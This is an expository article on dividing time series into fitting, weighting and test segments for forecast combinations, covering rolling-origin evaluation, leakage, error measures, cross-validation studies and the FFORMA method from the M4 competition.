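# Splitting time series to train and test forecast combinations without leakage

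## How a time series is divided into fitting, weighting and test segments

A time series is a sequence of observations in time order, such as a shop's monthly sales or a hospital's weekly admissions. A forecast combination merges the predictions of several forecasting methods, called base methods, into one prediction of the series' future values. The simplest combination averages them. The rule for merging the predictions is called the combination model, and it can be fixed in advance or learned from data.

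*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of combining forecasts to Francis Galton, who noticed at an ox-weight-judging competition in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses was remarkably close to the animal's true weight. A 1969 paper by Bates and Granger made combination a research subject, and by 2021 nearly 14% of published forecasting papers concerned it. Combining helps when the base methods draw on partly different information, so that some of their errors cancel. It also means the forecaster doesn't have to rely on one method when trends or seasonal patterns may change. The gains are usually smaller than if the errors cancelled completely, because base methods tend to use similar data in similar ways and miss in the same direction.

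Unlike a plain average, a combination with unequal weights requires evidence about how good the base methods are, so the forecaster divides the series into three consecutive segments. The forecaster fits the base methods on the earliest part, the fitting segment. On the middle part, the weighting segment, the forecaster compares the base methods' forecasts with the actual values and fits the combination model to that comparison. The forecaster uses the last part, the test segment, only to measure the error of the finished system.

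### Why in-sample errors give the wrong weights

Fitting the base methods on all the available history and then weighting them by how closely they match it would be simpler but flawed, as a small calculation shows.

Let two base methods forecast the same observation y as f₁ and f₂, and combine them as w f₁ + (1 − w) f₂. Their errors are e₁ = y − f₁ and e₂ = y − f₂, so the error of the combination is

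w e₁ + (1 − w) e₂ = e₂ + w(e₁ − e₂).

Least squares picks the w that minimises the sum of the squares of this expression over all the observations in the comparison. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

Σ (e₁ − e₂)(e₂ + w(e₁ − e₂)) = 0,

and solving for w gives the weight on method 1:

w = Σ e₂(e₂ − e₁) / Σ (e₁ − e₂)².

Suppose method 1 is so flexible that it reproduces its training data exactly, as a lookup table would. On four training observations, its errors are all 0, while a smoother method 2 has errors (1, 1, −1, −1). The numerator and denominator of w both equal 4, so w = 1 and method 2 receives zero weight.

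Both methods now forecast four observations that neither has seen. Method 1 misses by (2, −2, 2, −2), and method 2 again by (1, 1, −1, −1). The in-sample weight of 1 gives a mean squared error of 4, whereas method 2 alone would have given 1. Recomputing the weight from the held-out errors gives a numerator of −1 + 3 + 3 − 1 = 4 and a denominator of 1 + 9 + 9 + 1 = 20, so w = 0.2. The combined errors become (1.2, 0.4, −0.4, −1.2), with a mean squared error of 0.8, which is lower than that of either method alone. Method 1 is much less accurate than method 2 but still gets a fifth of the weight, because its errors here are uncorrelated with those of method 2 and partly offset them.

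The figure of 0.8 is optimistic, though, because least squares chose w = 0.2 as the weight that does best on those same four observations. We need the third segment to measure how well the combination does on new ones.

*Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions* (Chen, Klusowski and Tan, 2023) describes the same collapse onto one method in a nested sequence of regression models. Each model contains all the terms of the one before, so it fits the training data at least as closely, and minimising the training error over the weights puts all the weight on the most complex model. Leo Breiman, who made combining regressions practical in 1996, therefore learned the weights by cross-validation, using predictions of observations left out of the fitting. He also required the weights to be non-negative, because unconstrained weights often overfitted even with cross-validation. Across real and simulated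 data, the resulting combination consistently had a lower mean squared error than the single model with the best cross-validation score.

Breiman built on Wolpert's *Stacked Generalization* (1992), which gave stacking its name. Wolpert's basic version removes one example from the data, trains the base methods on the rest, and uses each of them to predict the missing outcome. These predictions and the true outcome form one training example for the combination model. Repeating this for every example produces the full training set. The procedure then retrains the base methods on all the data and passes their predictions for a new case to the combination model. Current software follows the same principle. *Combine predictors using stacking*, a documentation page for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes a combination model trained on "out-of-fold" predictions, meaning predictions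 for portions of the data left out in turn.

Chen and colleagues add a penalty for complexity to the training error instead of using held-out data, and prove under their conditions that the combination beats the best single model. But their theory assumes a known noise level and a sequence of models chosen independently of the outcomes. Even then, the simplest form of the penalty corrects the error estimate only for weights fixed in advance. Forecasters who combine, say, a neural network with exponential smoothing have no comparable formula, so they need forecasts of data that the methods have not seen.

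### Forecast origins and what happens at each one

Wolpert's procedure trains the base methods on examples from both sides of the one left out. In a time series, some of those examples come after the observation to be predicted. Ordinary cross-validation can still be valid for some series and models, but keeping to time order is safer. The forecast origin is the last time point whose data a forecast may use. The horizon, H, is the number of steps ahead to forecast from the origin. The origin's window is the H observations that follow it, which are compared with the forecast.

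Fixed-origin evaluation forecasts from only one point in the series, the origin. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, point out that a single series then gives only one error for each step of the horizon, and that these errors may reflect something peculiar to the period being forecast. Rolling-origin evaluation moves the origin forward and forecasts again, each time using only the data known at that origin. Some authors call it time series cross-validation or prequential evaluation.

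In the review *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, Tashman (2000) observed that researchers had argued at length about which series and error measures to use but had not formally analysed how to run the test itself, which made studies hard to replicate or compare. For individual series, Tashman recommended rolling the forecast origin, re-estimating the methods' coefficients as the origin moves, and using more than one test period. Few forecasting packages of the time implemented such tests adequately.

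Several settings define a rolling-origin scheme, and a description that omits one of them leaves the experiment ambiguous.

The stride is the distance between successive origins. A stride of 1 uses every possible origin, and a stride of H places the windows end to end.

The base methods can be trained on an expanding window, which includes all data up to the forecast origin, or a sliding window, which keeps a constant length by dropping the oldest observation as each new one is added. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend an expanding window for short series. Sliding makes little difference to a method such as exponential smoothing, which already gives the distant past hardly any weight, but it may help purely autoregressive machine-learning models, which cannot otherwise distinguish old data from new.

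Hewamalage and colleagues follow Tashman in distinguishing *updating*, which gives a method new observations but keeps its parameters fixed, from *recalibrating*, which re-estimates the parameters. Forecasters usually recalibrate classical statistical methods at each origin, but they more often update machine-learning models and retrain them only occasionally.

The combination weights can also stay fixed or change as the forecast origin moves. Bates and Granger proposed both kinds of scheme, as Wang and colleagues recount. One of their rules weights each base method in inverse proportion to its sum of squared errors over the most recent observations. Another uses all past errors but discounts the older ones. Such weights can adapt when the relative performance of the methods changes, but their estimates are noisier, and they do rather badly if performance hasn't changed.

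In every variant, if the data end at time E and the horizon is H, the last origin with a full window is E − H. *Rolling Origin*, Svetunkov's guide to an R package, gives an example with 25 observations and H = 3. The last origin with a full window is 22, so eight such origins run from 15 to 22. If data are scarce, the origins can instead run from 17 to 24, with the horizon shrinking at the end, which yields eight one-step, seven two-step and six three-step forecasts. In a three-way split, the rule applies at the end of the test segment and also at the end of the weighting segment, where it is easy to forget.

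### One split of 120 months

For example, ten years of monthly data with a six-month horizon can be split into months 1–60 for fitting, months 61–96 for weighting and months 97–120 for testing. The stride is also six months. To keep the example simple, the forecaster estimates the base methods' parameters once for each stage and then only updates them with new observations.

| Origin | Base methods estimated on | Window | Purpose |
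|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1–60 | 61–66 | weights |
| 66 | 1–60 | 67–72 | weights |
| 72 | 1–60 | 73–78 | weights |
| 78 | 1–60 | 79–84 | weights |
| 84 | 1–60 | 85–90 | weights |
| 90 | 1–60 | 91–96 | weights |
| 96 | 1–96 | 97–102 | test |
| 102 | 1–96 | 103–108 | test |
| 108 | 1–96 | 109–114 | test |
| 114 | 1–96 | 115–120 | test |

The forecaster fits each base method on months 1–60 and produces a six-month forecast from origin 60. The forecaster then adds months 61–66 to the inputs and forecasts again from origin 66, repeating this every six months up to origin 90. This gives each base method 36 forecasts to compare with the outcomes of months 61–96. With two methods, the formula for w uses the 36 pairs of errors.

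With the weight fixed, the forecaster refits the base methods on months 1–96 so that they also learn from the three years before the test period. From origin 96, the refitted methods forecast months 97–102, the combination model merges their forecasts using the fixed weight, and the forecaster records the error. The same happens at origins 102, 108 and 114. The forecaster then reports the average error over the 24 test months.

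Six weighting origins are not many, so one might prefer a stride of 1. The origins then run 60, 61, 62 and so on, but they must stop at 90, whose window is months 91–96, the last six of the weighting segment. The window of origin 91 is months 92–97, and month 97 is test data. A forecaster at origin 96 could not have had a weight that depends on the outcome of month 97, and the error measured on that month would be too low. The leak is small here, but with a horizon of 24 months the same mistake would let 23 months of the test segment into the weights.

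Stride 1 gives 31 origins and 186 errors for each base method instead of 36. The gain in information is smaller than the increase in errors, because the weighting segment still contains only 36 distinct outcomes. The windows of neighbouring origins share five of their six months, so one unusual month enters the sum up to six times.

If the weights are to change during the test, the same restriction applies at each new origin. At origin 102, months 97–102 have been observed, so the forecaster may use the errors of the forecast made at origin 96 to revise the weights, as someone working in real time could. But revising the updating rule itself after seeing the test errors would be leakage.

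### What refitting does to the weights

The forecaster estimates the weights using base methods trained on 60 months of data, then applies them to base methods trained on 96. This mismatch can distort the weights because more data does not help all methods equally. A seasonal average may improve little after five years of data, while a neural network may still be improving fast. The network's weight, estimated from the shorter training period, would then be too low.

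Recalibrating the base methods at every weighting origin, on 60, 66, 72, 78, 84 and finally 90 months, reduces the mismatch. The most recent errors then come from methods very similar to the final ones, though the early errors still count in the sum. A sliding scheme removes the difference in length by training on 60 months at each weighting origin and on months 37–96 for the final fit, but it discards three years of data. The forecaster can also skip the refit and test the same methods the weights were estimated for, accepting that they are out of date. Wolpert's original procedure retrains on all the data, but the mismatch is smaller there because leaving out one example barely changes the training set, whereas in the 120-month example the final fit uses 60% more data than the first.

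None of this is leakage, because it uses no future information. It can make the weights worse, but results on the test segment will accurately reflect the effect as long as the forecaster refits during the test in the same way they intend to in practice.

### The price of a third segment

The first fit of the base methods cannot use the months in the weighting segment, and neither fit can use the months in the test segment. A series of 120 months is long enough to allow this. With 48 months and the same horizon, a comparable split might be 24 months for fitting, 12 for weighting and 12 for testing. A method then has to learn a yearly pattern from two years of data, the weights are based on two windows, and the test uses two more.

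The four held-out observations used earlier show how badly this can turn out. With all four, the weight on method 1 was 0.2. If the forecaster had seen only the first and fourth, the errors would have been (2, −2) for method 1 and (1, −1) for method 2, and the formula would have given w = −1, which means subtracting method 1's forecast from twice method 2's. That combination is perfect on those two observations, but over all four its mean squared error is 8, twice that of the worse method alone. The second and third observations alone give w = 1/3. Breiman's ban on negative weights would have limited the damage in the first case by setting w to 0. In an early comparison of regression-based combinations that Wang and colleagues cite, weights restricted in this way did at least as well as the simple average and better than the other regression schemes.

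The difficulty grows with the number of base methods. For N methods with unbiased forecasts, the weights that sum to one and minimise the error variance are

w = S⁻¹**1** / (**1**′S⁻¹**1**),

where S is the N × N covariance matrix of their forecast errors and **1** is a column of ones. With ten methods, S has 55 distinct entries, and the weighting segment of the example offers 36 months from which to estimate them. Bates and Granger suspected that forecasters would do better to ignore the correlations and use each method's own error variance only, and larger studies in the following years bore them out.

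Equal weights require no estimation, yet they are hard to beat, which is known as the forecast combination puzzle. In the M4 competition, a public contest with 100,000 series, an equally weighted combination came third on the yearly series. In most of the explanations that Wang and colleagues review, the cause is error in estimating the weights, which can easily exceed the gain from better weights, particularly when the best weights are nearly equal. However, Zischke and colleagues argued in 2022 that in large samples the variability comes entirely from estimating the base methods, not the weights. A series of 48 months is not a large sample, so error in estimating the weights seems the more relevant explanation there.

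An equally weighted average doesn't need a weighting segment, so its base methods can be fitted on all of months 1–96. The test should include this average for comparison, because learned weights that don't beat it on months 97–120 haven't justified the data set aside to estimate them. The combination model can also be learned from many series at once, so that each needs to contribute only a short weighting segment. Wang and colleagues note that stacking one series at a time requires long series and uses the data inefficiently.

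### Where leakage can enter

Leakage is the use, in fitting or selection, of information that would not have been available at the forecast origin. It is called look-ahead when the information comes from after the origin. Leakage can occur even with a correct split, because much of the processing happens before the series is split. The most common example is scaling. Dividing all 120 months by their overall maximum gives a method fitted on months 1–60 information about how high the series will eventually go. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that smoothing the whole series, or decomposing it into trend and seasonal parts, also carries later values into earlier ones. Features such as the strength of the seasonal pattern do the same if they are computed once over the full series instead of anew at each origin. Hewamalage and colleagues also describe a timing problem. A one-day-ahead model whose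 inputs summarise the whole of today cannot run before midnight, so staff who go home at five cannot use it to forecast one day ahead. When one model learns from many series, the training part of one may cover a later period than the test part of another, so the model can learn about a shock that hit both before it forecasts the second. Tuning can leak across either boundary between segments. If the forecaster chooses a base method's settings by its error on months 61–96, its forecasts of those months are no longer properly held out, and the weights will favour whichever method received the most tuning. Similarly, choosing the base methods or the combination model by their score on the test segment makes that score too favourable.

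### Two ways to score a forecast

Squared error suits the algebra above but depends on the units of the series, so a set of series measured in different units, or merely of very different sizes, has no meaningful average. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, to deal with this. It divides the size of the forecast errors by that of the errors a naive forecast would have made on the series' own history. Let T be the origin, y(t) the observation and f(t) the forecast for time t, and m the number of observations in a seasonal cycle (12 for monthly data). Then

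MASE = A / Q, where

A = (1/H) Σ |y(t) − f(t)|, summed over t = T+1, …, T+H,

Q = (1/(T − m)) Σ |y(t) − y(t−m)|, summed over t = m+1, …, T.

Q is the average error of forecasting each value as "the same as one season ago". With m = 1, the forecast is "the same as last time", and Hyndman and Koehler reported their results using this version. At origin 96 in the example, Q averages 84 differences, from month 13 to month 96. If they average 5 units, and the combination's forecasts for months 97–102 are off by 4 units on average, the MASE is 4/5 = 0.8.

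Percentage errors also remove the units, but they become infinite when an observation is zero, as often happens in sales of slow-moving products. The MASE is undefined only if Q is zero, which happens when the history repeats itself exactly. A MASE below 1 means that the errors are smaller than the naive forecast's errors *in the past*. If months 97–102 are calm, a naive forecast might also score below 1, so it should be included in the comparison as a separate method.

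Both squared error and MASE judge a single number per month. Many forecasting systems instead state quantiles: a forecast q for the quantile level τ = 0.9 is a value that the outcome should stay below nine times in ten. The quantile loss for an outcome y is

L(q, y) = τ(y − q) if y > q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y ≤ q.

With τ = 0.9 and q = 100, an outcome of 110 gives a loss of 9 and an outcome of 90 gives a loss of 1. Because each unit of error adds nine times as much loss when the forecast is too low as when it is too high, forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting the 90% quantile they actually believe. At τ = 0.5 the loss is half the absolute error. According to lecture slides from CUSO, which runs doctoral courses for universities in western Switzerland, integrating the loss over all levels τ gives the continuous ranked probability score, a standard measure for complete predictive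 distributions (some authors include a factor of 2).

The choice of score also matters in the weighting segment. Forecasts of the mean minimise expected squared error, while forecasts of the median minimise expected absolute error and the MASE. A combination with least-squares weights is therefore fitted to forecast the mean, but testing it with the MASE favours forecasts of the median. The mean and median coincide on a symmetric series, and Hewamalage and colleagues cite a large-sample comparison in which such mismatches had an insignificant effect on accuracy. On skewed series, such as sales with many zeros, it is worth fitting the weights with the same score used in the test segment. Neither absolute error nor quantile loss yields a closed formula like the one for w, but linear programming can find the minimising weights from the same held-out forecasts at the same origins.

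## Comparing rolling-origin evaluation with cross-validation on real and simulated series

Keeping to time order leaves less data for setting the weights. In the 120-month example, the weights depend on the base methods' forecasts of months 61–96, and not on how well those methods would have predicted the first 60 months. K-fold cross-validation holds out each of K parts, or folds, in turn, so every observation gets a held-out prediction. Machine-learning researchers often evaluate forecasts this way, whereas forecasters traditionally reserve the end of the series for testing. Bergmeir and Benítez (2012), in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, tested whether the theoretical objections to cross-validation matter in practice. Later researchers repeated the comparison on series that drift, with results less favourable to cross-validation.

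### From a series to rows

Cross-validation needs separate examples, so the researchers first turn the series into rows. Each row holds p consecutive values as inputs and the next value as the target. With p = 2, the series 5, 7, 6, 9, 8 becomes three rows:

| Row | Inputs | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 7, 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 6, 9 | 8 |

A method trained to predict the target from these inputs is purely autoregressive, because the inputs are all past values of the series. The method can be a linear regression, a neural network or a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

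Shuffled cross-validation assigns rows to folds at random. If it holds out row 2 and trains on rows 1 and 3, row 3 comes from the future and has the held-out value 9 as one of its inputs. The training and test data are therefore not independent, as Bergmeir (2013) points out in *New Approaches in Time Series Forecasting*. Cross-validation also assumes that the process behind the series stays the same over time, but it may change.

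Several schemes are designed to reduce the overlap while keeping the efficiency of cross-validation. The next table shows one round of each for 100 rows with five inputs per row, alongside two schemes that preserve time order.

| Scheme | Training rows | Test rows |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled cross-validation | 80 random rows | the other 20 |
| Blocked cross-validation | 1–40 and 61–100 | 41–60 |
| Blocked cross-validation with gaps | 1–35 and 66–100 | 41–60 |
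| Rolling origin, expanding window | 1–40 | 41–60 |
| Last block | 1–80 | 81–100 |

Blocked cross-validation holds out consecutive rows, so the training and test data overlap only at the edges of the block, where, for example, row 61 has the targets of rows 56–60 as its inputs. Dropping five rows on each side of the block removes this overlap. One can also shuffle first and then drop the neighbours of every test row, but with 20 random test rows out of 100 and five neighbours dropped on either side of each, only about eight training rows remain on average.

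### How to test an error estimate

In all the experiments here, the researcher sets aside the final part of a series and applies each scheme to the earlier part to estimate a method's error. The researcher then trains the method on the whole earlier part and forecasts the final part to measure the actual error. If a scheme's estimate is 4.6 and the actual error is 5.0, the miss is −0.4 and the estimate was too optimistic. Over many series, the average miss is the scheme's bias, and the spread of the misses around that average is its variance. The mean squared miss equals the squared bias plus the variance.

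Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (*Evaluating time series forecasting models*, 2019) set aside the last 30% of each series, and Schnaubelt (*A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, 2019) set aside the last 20%. Both studies used one-step-ahead forecasts.

### Stationary series

In these experiments, a series is stationary if its mean, its variance and the correlation between values a given distance apart stay constant over time. Bergmeir and Benítez compared six evaluation procedures, using four learning methods on simulated and real series, and found no practical consequences of cross-validation's theoretical flaws. Selecting models by cross-validation was more robust than selecting them on the last block. They recommended blocked cross-validation as the standard because it uses all the data and largely avoids the theoretical problems.

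The comparison was somewhat uneven, though. Cerqueira and colleagues object that K-fold cross-validation averages several error estimates, while the last block, like any fixed-origin test, gives only one. They therefore added schemes that respect time order but test on several periods. In one of these, repeated holdout, the researcher draws ten random forecast origins, trains on the 60% of the available series immediately before each origin and tests on the 10% that follows. This amounts to rolling-origin evaluation with a sliding window and random origins.

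Cerqueira and colleagues compared eleven schemes on three kinds of simulated stationary process, with 1,000 series of 200 values each. In the first, each value depended on the previous three. Rolling-origin evaluation in blocks with a gap ranked best, repeated holdout beat every form of cross-validation, and testing only on the last block ranked worst. On a moving-average process, where a random shock affects both its own period and the next, cross-validation ranked best and the rolling-origin schemes worst. On the seasonal series, the ranks were close together. Much of the advantage that Bergmeir and Benítez found for cross-validation may therefore have come from testing on several periods. Varying the length of the simulated series from 100 to 3,000 values had no noticeable effect, so Cerqueira and colleagues did not find that cross-validation's efficient use of data matters more on short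 series.

They also used 62 real series, including electricity loads, river flows and share prices, and 31 of these passed a test for stationarity. On those 31, shuffled cross-validation had the best average rank and repeated holdout came second. The ranking changed in a later run of the experiment with 174 real series, where the blocked forms did best on the stationary series and shuffled cross-validation was among the worst.

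The differences between methods can also be small, which rankings don't show. Schnaubelt simulated stationary autoregressive series of 10,000 values and measured error as the percentage of the variance that a model leaves unexplained. For linear regression, the error estimates were typically off (root mean square) by 1.8 percentage points with shuffled or blocked cross-validation, 1.9 with an expanding window, and 3.0 with the last 10% as a single test block. On stationary series, then, the number of test periods matters more than whether all the training data come before them.

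### When shuffling is valid

*A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) gives a theoretical reason for these results. It shows that standard K-fold cross-validation can be used for a purely autoregressive model if the series is stationary and the model's errors are uncorrelated. The errors are uncorrelated, for example, if the model nests a more appropriate one, as a model with twelve lags nests one with three. Machine-learning methods often have more inputs than they need, and cross-validation can then detect whether they overfit.

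Uncorrelated errors matter because they keep neighbouring rows from leaking information about a test row's target. Once a model has used all the useful information in the test row's inputs, only a new shock remains, and the shocks in the rows before and after don't help predict its size. In simulations and on a real example, Bergmeir and colleagues found that K-fold cross-validation did better than both time-ordered testing and the scheme that drops the neighbours of each random test row.

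Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, disputes part of this. Let μᵢ be the best possible prediction of yᵢ from the past, so that yᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ, and let mᵢ be the prediction of a model trained without row i. The squared error is

(yᵢ − mᵢ)² = εᵢ² + 2εᵢ(μᵢ − mᵢ) + (μᵢ − mᵢ)².

The first term is the same for every model, and the last measures how far the model's prediction is from the best prediction. Cross-validation therefore ranks models correctly on average if the middle term averages zero, which requires mᵢ to be uncorrelated with the shock εᵢ.

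Suppose the true process is yᵢ = ρyᵢ₋₁ + εᵢ. The prediction is then mᵢ = r yᵢ₋₁, where r is the estimate of ρ from all the other rows. The next row uses yᵢ as its input, and yᵢ contains εᵢ, so the held-out shock influences r. The middle term may therefore not average zero, even if the errors are uncorrelated. The last row is the only exception, because no later row contains its target. The resulting bias can differ between models and so change which one is chosen. Lusompa suggests block methods for anyone concerned about it.

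The objection is correct, but the bias may still be small. It disappears as the series grows, because r settles at a fixed value. In Schnaubelt's stationary simulation, the total bias of shuffled cross-validation was only 0.04 percentage points, but there were 8,000 values to train on. The bias could be larger in a series of 96 months.

The argument can also fail in more common ways, one of which is correlated residuals. If a model has too few lags, it may forecast too low for several months in a row. Under shuffled cross-validation, a random forest can then train on the months on either side of the held-out month, which have similar inputs, and reproduce their residuals in its forecast. The later month wouldn't be available at a real forecast origin, so the estimated error is too low. In *CVar*, Caceres and Hyndman document an R function that cross-validates autoregressive models with random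 or blocked folds and applies a Ljung-Box test, a standard check for correlated residuals. If the test detects correlation, the condition has failed and the forecaster shouldn't rely on the cross-validated error.

Inputs that contain later values cause worse leakage. If a forecaster adds a centred three-month average, a = (yₜ₋₂ + yₜ₋₁ + yₜ)/3, to the inputs for predicting yₜ, a linear regression can recover the target exactly as 3a − yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂. Using blocked folds or leaving gaps between training and test data doesn't help, because the leak is within each row. Rolling-origin evaluation doesn't prevent the leak either if the averaging comes before the split.

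### Series that drift

The third condition, stationarity, fails most often in practice. On the 31 non-stationary series that Cerqueira and colleagues tested, repeated holdout and the last block gave the best estimates, and shuffled cross-validation was among the worst. Across all 62 series, cross-validation tended to underestimate the error and the time-ordered schemes to overestimate it. A model tested at an early origin has had less data to learn from than the final one, which helps explain the overestimate. Their main results come from a rule-based regression method, but a random forest and a penalised linear regression led to similar conclusions. Most of the series were hourly or daily, with roughly 1,000 to 3,000 values, so the findings may not apply to short monthly series.

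Schnaubelt's simulations show how much drift matters, since the drift in them is known. In each of nine kinds of process, one property changed over time. Schnaubelt drew 1,000 series of each kind and applied linear regression, a random forest and a small neural network. Every scheme used ten splits, except those that test on a single last block. The following table gives typical misses for linear regression in percentage points, converted from Schnaubelt's mean squared values.

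| What changes over time | Shuffled | Blocked | Rolling origin, expanding window | Last 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| The mean jumps | 16.1 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| Coefficients fall steadily by 10% | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Coefficients wander at random | 16.1 | 15.0 | 12.6 | 9.7 |
| Coefficients rise and fall in cycles | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| The variance of the shocks shrinks | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

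Shuffling biases the estimate most when the mean jumps. Its training rows lie on both sides of almost every test row, so the model has already been trained on data from the new level when it predicts the first values after a jump. On average, the shuffled estimate was 10.2 points too low, compared with 2.8 for blocked cross-validation and 1.1 for the expanding window. But when the coefficients are cyclical, old data become relevant again and cross-validation keeps its advantage.

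Schnaubelt explains the pattern with an approximation for a model with one lag. Let φₜ be the true coefficient in the middle of the training data, φᵥ the coefficient at the time of the test, and n the number of training observations. Leaving out a correction for curvature, the share of variance explained is

R² ≈ φᵥ² − (φᵥ − φₜ)² − (1 − φₜ²)/n.

The first term is the most that any model could explain at the time of the test. The second is the loss from learning an outdated coefficient, and the third is the loss from limited data. Cross-validation reduces the third term, but it also tests on periods when the first two may have been quite different.

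If a coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.7 over the whole series and the last fifth is set aside, the coefficient averages 0.71 in that fifth, so the first term is about 0.50. Cross-validation spreads its tests over the first four fifths, where the coefficient averages 0.76 and the first term is about 0.58. An expanding window that begins testing after 40% of those four fifths gives about 0.55, and testing on only their last tenth gives about 0.52. The estimate improves as the test data get closer to the present. But a single short block is noisy, which is why the last 10% doesn't give the best estimate in every row of the table.

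The best scheme therefore depends on the strength of the drift and the length of the series. With 10,000 values and steadily falling coefficients, the schemes with several splits performed about equally until the fall reached roughly 6%. Time-ordered schemes with several origins did best between 6% and 18%, and evaluating on the last block did best above 18%. With the fall fixed at 10%, cross-validation, especially blocked, was the most accurate on series of fewer than 2,000 values, because training on less data reduced accuracy more than the drift did. This result matters to a forecaster with 120 months of data, but it depends on the drift being mild, and 120 months are rarely enough to establish that.

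To see whether the pattern appears in real data, Schnaubelt drew 1,000 samples from the daily returns of S&P 500 shares between 1990 and 2015, each with 250 shares and 1,000 trading days. The models predicted whether a share would beat the median return that day. All the schemes underestimated the error rate. For the random forest, the average underestimate was 0.89 percentage points with shuffled cross-validation, 0.41 with blocked cross-validation and 0.27 with the expanding window. Models for this kind of task are typically right only about 54% of the time, so 0.89 points is more than a fifth of their edge over guessing.

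### What this means for combination weights

These experiments measured how well a scheme predicts the error of a single model. None of them fitted combination weights, which can be good even when the scheme's error estimates are badly biased. For example, if a scheme shrinks the errors of both base methods by the same factor, the least-squares weight w doesn't change, because the factor cancels between the numerator and denominator of w.

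Bias from leakage distorts the combination weights when it favours one method. Suppose two methods have uncorrelated errors with true mean squared errors of 4 and 2. The best weight on method 1 is 2/(4 + 2) = 1/3, which gives the combination a mean squared error of 1.33. If leakage lowers method 1's estimated mean squared error to 2, both methods get a weight of 1/2, and the combination's true mean squared error rises to 1.5. If leakage instead halved both estimates, to 2 and 1, the weight on method 1 would stay at 1/3.

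The S&P 500 results suggest that shuffling favours some methods. With shuffled folds, the estimated error rate was too low by 0.89 points for the random forest and 0.43 for the neural network. This would give the forest an undeserved advantage of 0.46 points. The difference in bias between the two methods was 0.14 points with blocked folds and 0.05 with an expanding window. This evidence is indirect and comes from one data set, but it is what one would expect if flexible methods gain most from having near neighbours of the test rows in their training data. For choosing combination weights, this difference between methods is a stronger argument against shuffling than the size of the bias.

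Blocked cross-validation is the more serious alternative to rolling origins. Applied to months 1–96 of the example, it would provide held-out forecasts for most of those months, instead of only the last 36, and leave the test segment untouched. The additional forecasts could reduce the estimation error that often makes learned weights perform worse than equal ones. But blocked cross-validation would also give old errors as much influence as recent ones, which is harmful if the relative accuracy of the methods has changed.

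One practical obstacle to cross-validation is that it can leave a gap in the middle of a series. This is easy to handle in a regression on rows but awkward in exponential smoothing, which updates its estimate of the level from one observation to the next. Many combinations include such a method. Barrow and Crone, in *Cross-validation aggregation for combining autoregressive neural network forecasts*, avoid the problem by combining only neural networks, which they train on different splits of the series.

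The forecast horizon is the other obstacle to shuffling. Cerqueira and colleagues and Schnaubelt tested forecasts one step ahead, where a good model's errors can be uncorrelated. Two-step errors are generally correlated. For the process yₜ = ρyₜ₋₁ + εₜ, even the best possible forecast from origin t has error εₜ₊₂ + ρεₜ₊₁, and the one from origin t + 1 has error εₜ₊₃ + ρεₜ₊₂, so both include the shock εₜ₊₂. At longer horizons, more neighbouring forecasts share shocks, so shuffling loses its justification even for a stationary series and a correct model.

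Gaps can restore the separation, but they must be wide. For a model that uses p lags to predict H steps ahead, p + H − 1 rows must be removed on each side of the test block. With twelve lags and a six-month horizon, that is 17 rows per side. Months 1–96 yield 79 rows, so testing on a block of twelve in the middle leaves 33 for training. The first rolling-origin fit, on months 1–60, has 43 training rows.

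## FFORMA: learning combination weights from many series in the M4 competition

Rolling origins and blocked folds both use a series' own history to estimate its weights, and many series are too short for that. The shortest yearly series in the M4 competition had 13 observations, and entrants had to forecast the next six. Holding out the last six of the 13 leaves seven to fit the base methods and only six errors per method to estimate the weights.

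*FFORMA*, short for feature-based forecast model averaging (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2020), avoids this problem by learning one rule from a collection of series. The rule takes features of a series, such as the strength of its trend, and returns a weight for each base method.

### The hidden test

M4 ran from 1 January to 31 May 2018, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page. Entrants received 100,000 series from fields such as economics, finance and demography. The organisers kept back the next H values of each one, with H depending on the frequency. Cawood and van Zyl (2022), in *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies*, give the numbers:

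| Frequency | Series | Horizon H |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 6 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 8 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 18 |
| Weekly | 359 | 13 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 14 |
| Hourly | 414 | 48 |

The hidden values served as the test segment. Entrants could not use them to fit weights or choose a method, so they had to take any weighting segment from the data they had received.

The organisers ranked entries by the overall weighted average, or OWA, which combines the MASE with a percentage error called the sMAPE. The sMAPE averages 200 |y − f| / (|y| + |f|) over the horizon, where y is the outcome and f the forecast. Each measure is divided by the score of Naive2, a benchmark that removes the seasonal pattern, repeats the last value and puts the pattern back:

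OWA = ½ (MASE / MASE of Naive2 + sMAPE / sMAPE of Naive2).

An OWA of 0.9 therefore means errors about 10% smaller than those of Naive2.

### The procedure, step by step

Take a monthly series with 69 observations, for which M4 required forecasts of months 70–87. Montero-Manso (2018), in *Methodology*, describes a procedure that treats it as follows:

1. Cut off the last 18 months, leaving months 1–51.
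2. Compute 42 features from months 1–51. They include autocorrelations, the strength of trend and seasonality, and the length of the series.
3. Fit nine base methods to months 1–51 and forecast months 52–69.
4. Compute each method's OWA on months 52–69.
5. Do the same for every other series, then train one model on the whole collection to turn features into weights.
6. Refit the base methods on months 1–69, recompute the features from the same months, obtain the weights from the trained model and combine the nine forecasts of months 70–87.

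All nine were standard methods from an R package that fits them automatically. Three were very simple: repeating the last value, repeating the last value from the same season, and extending the average past change. The others were ARIMA, exponential smoothing, the Theta method, a small neural network and two models built around seasonal patterns.

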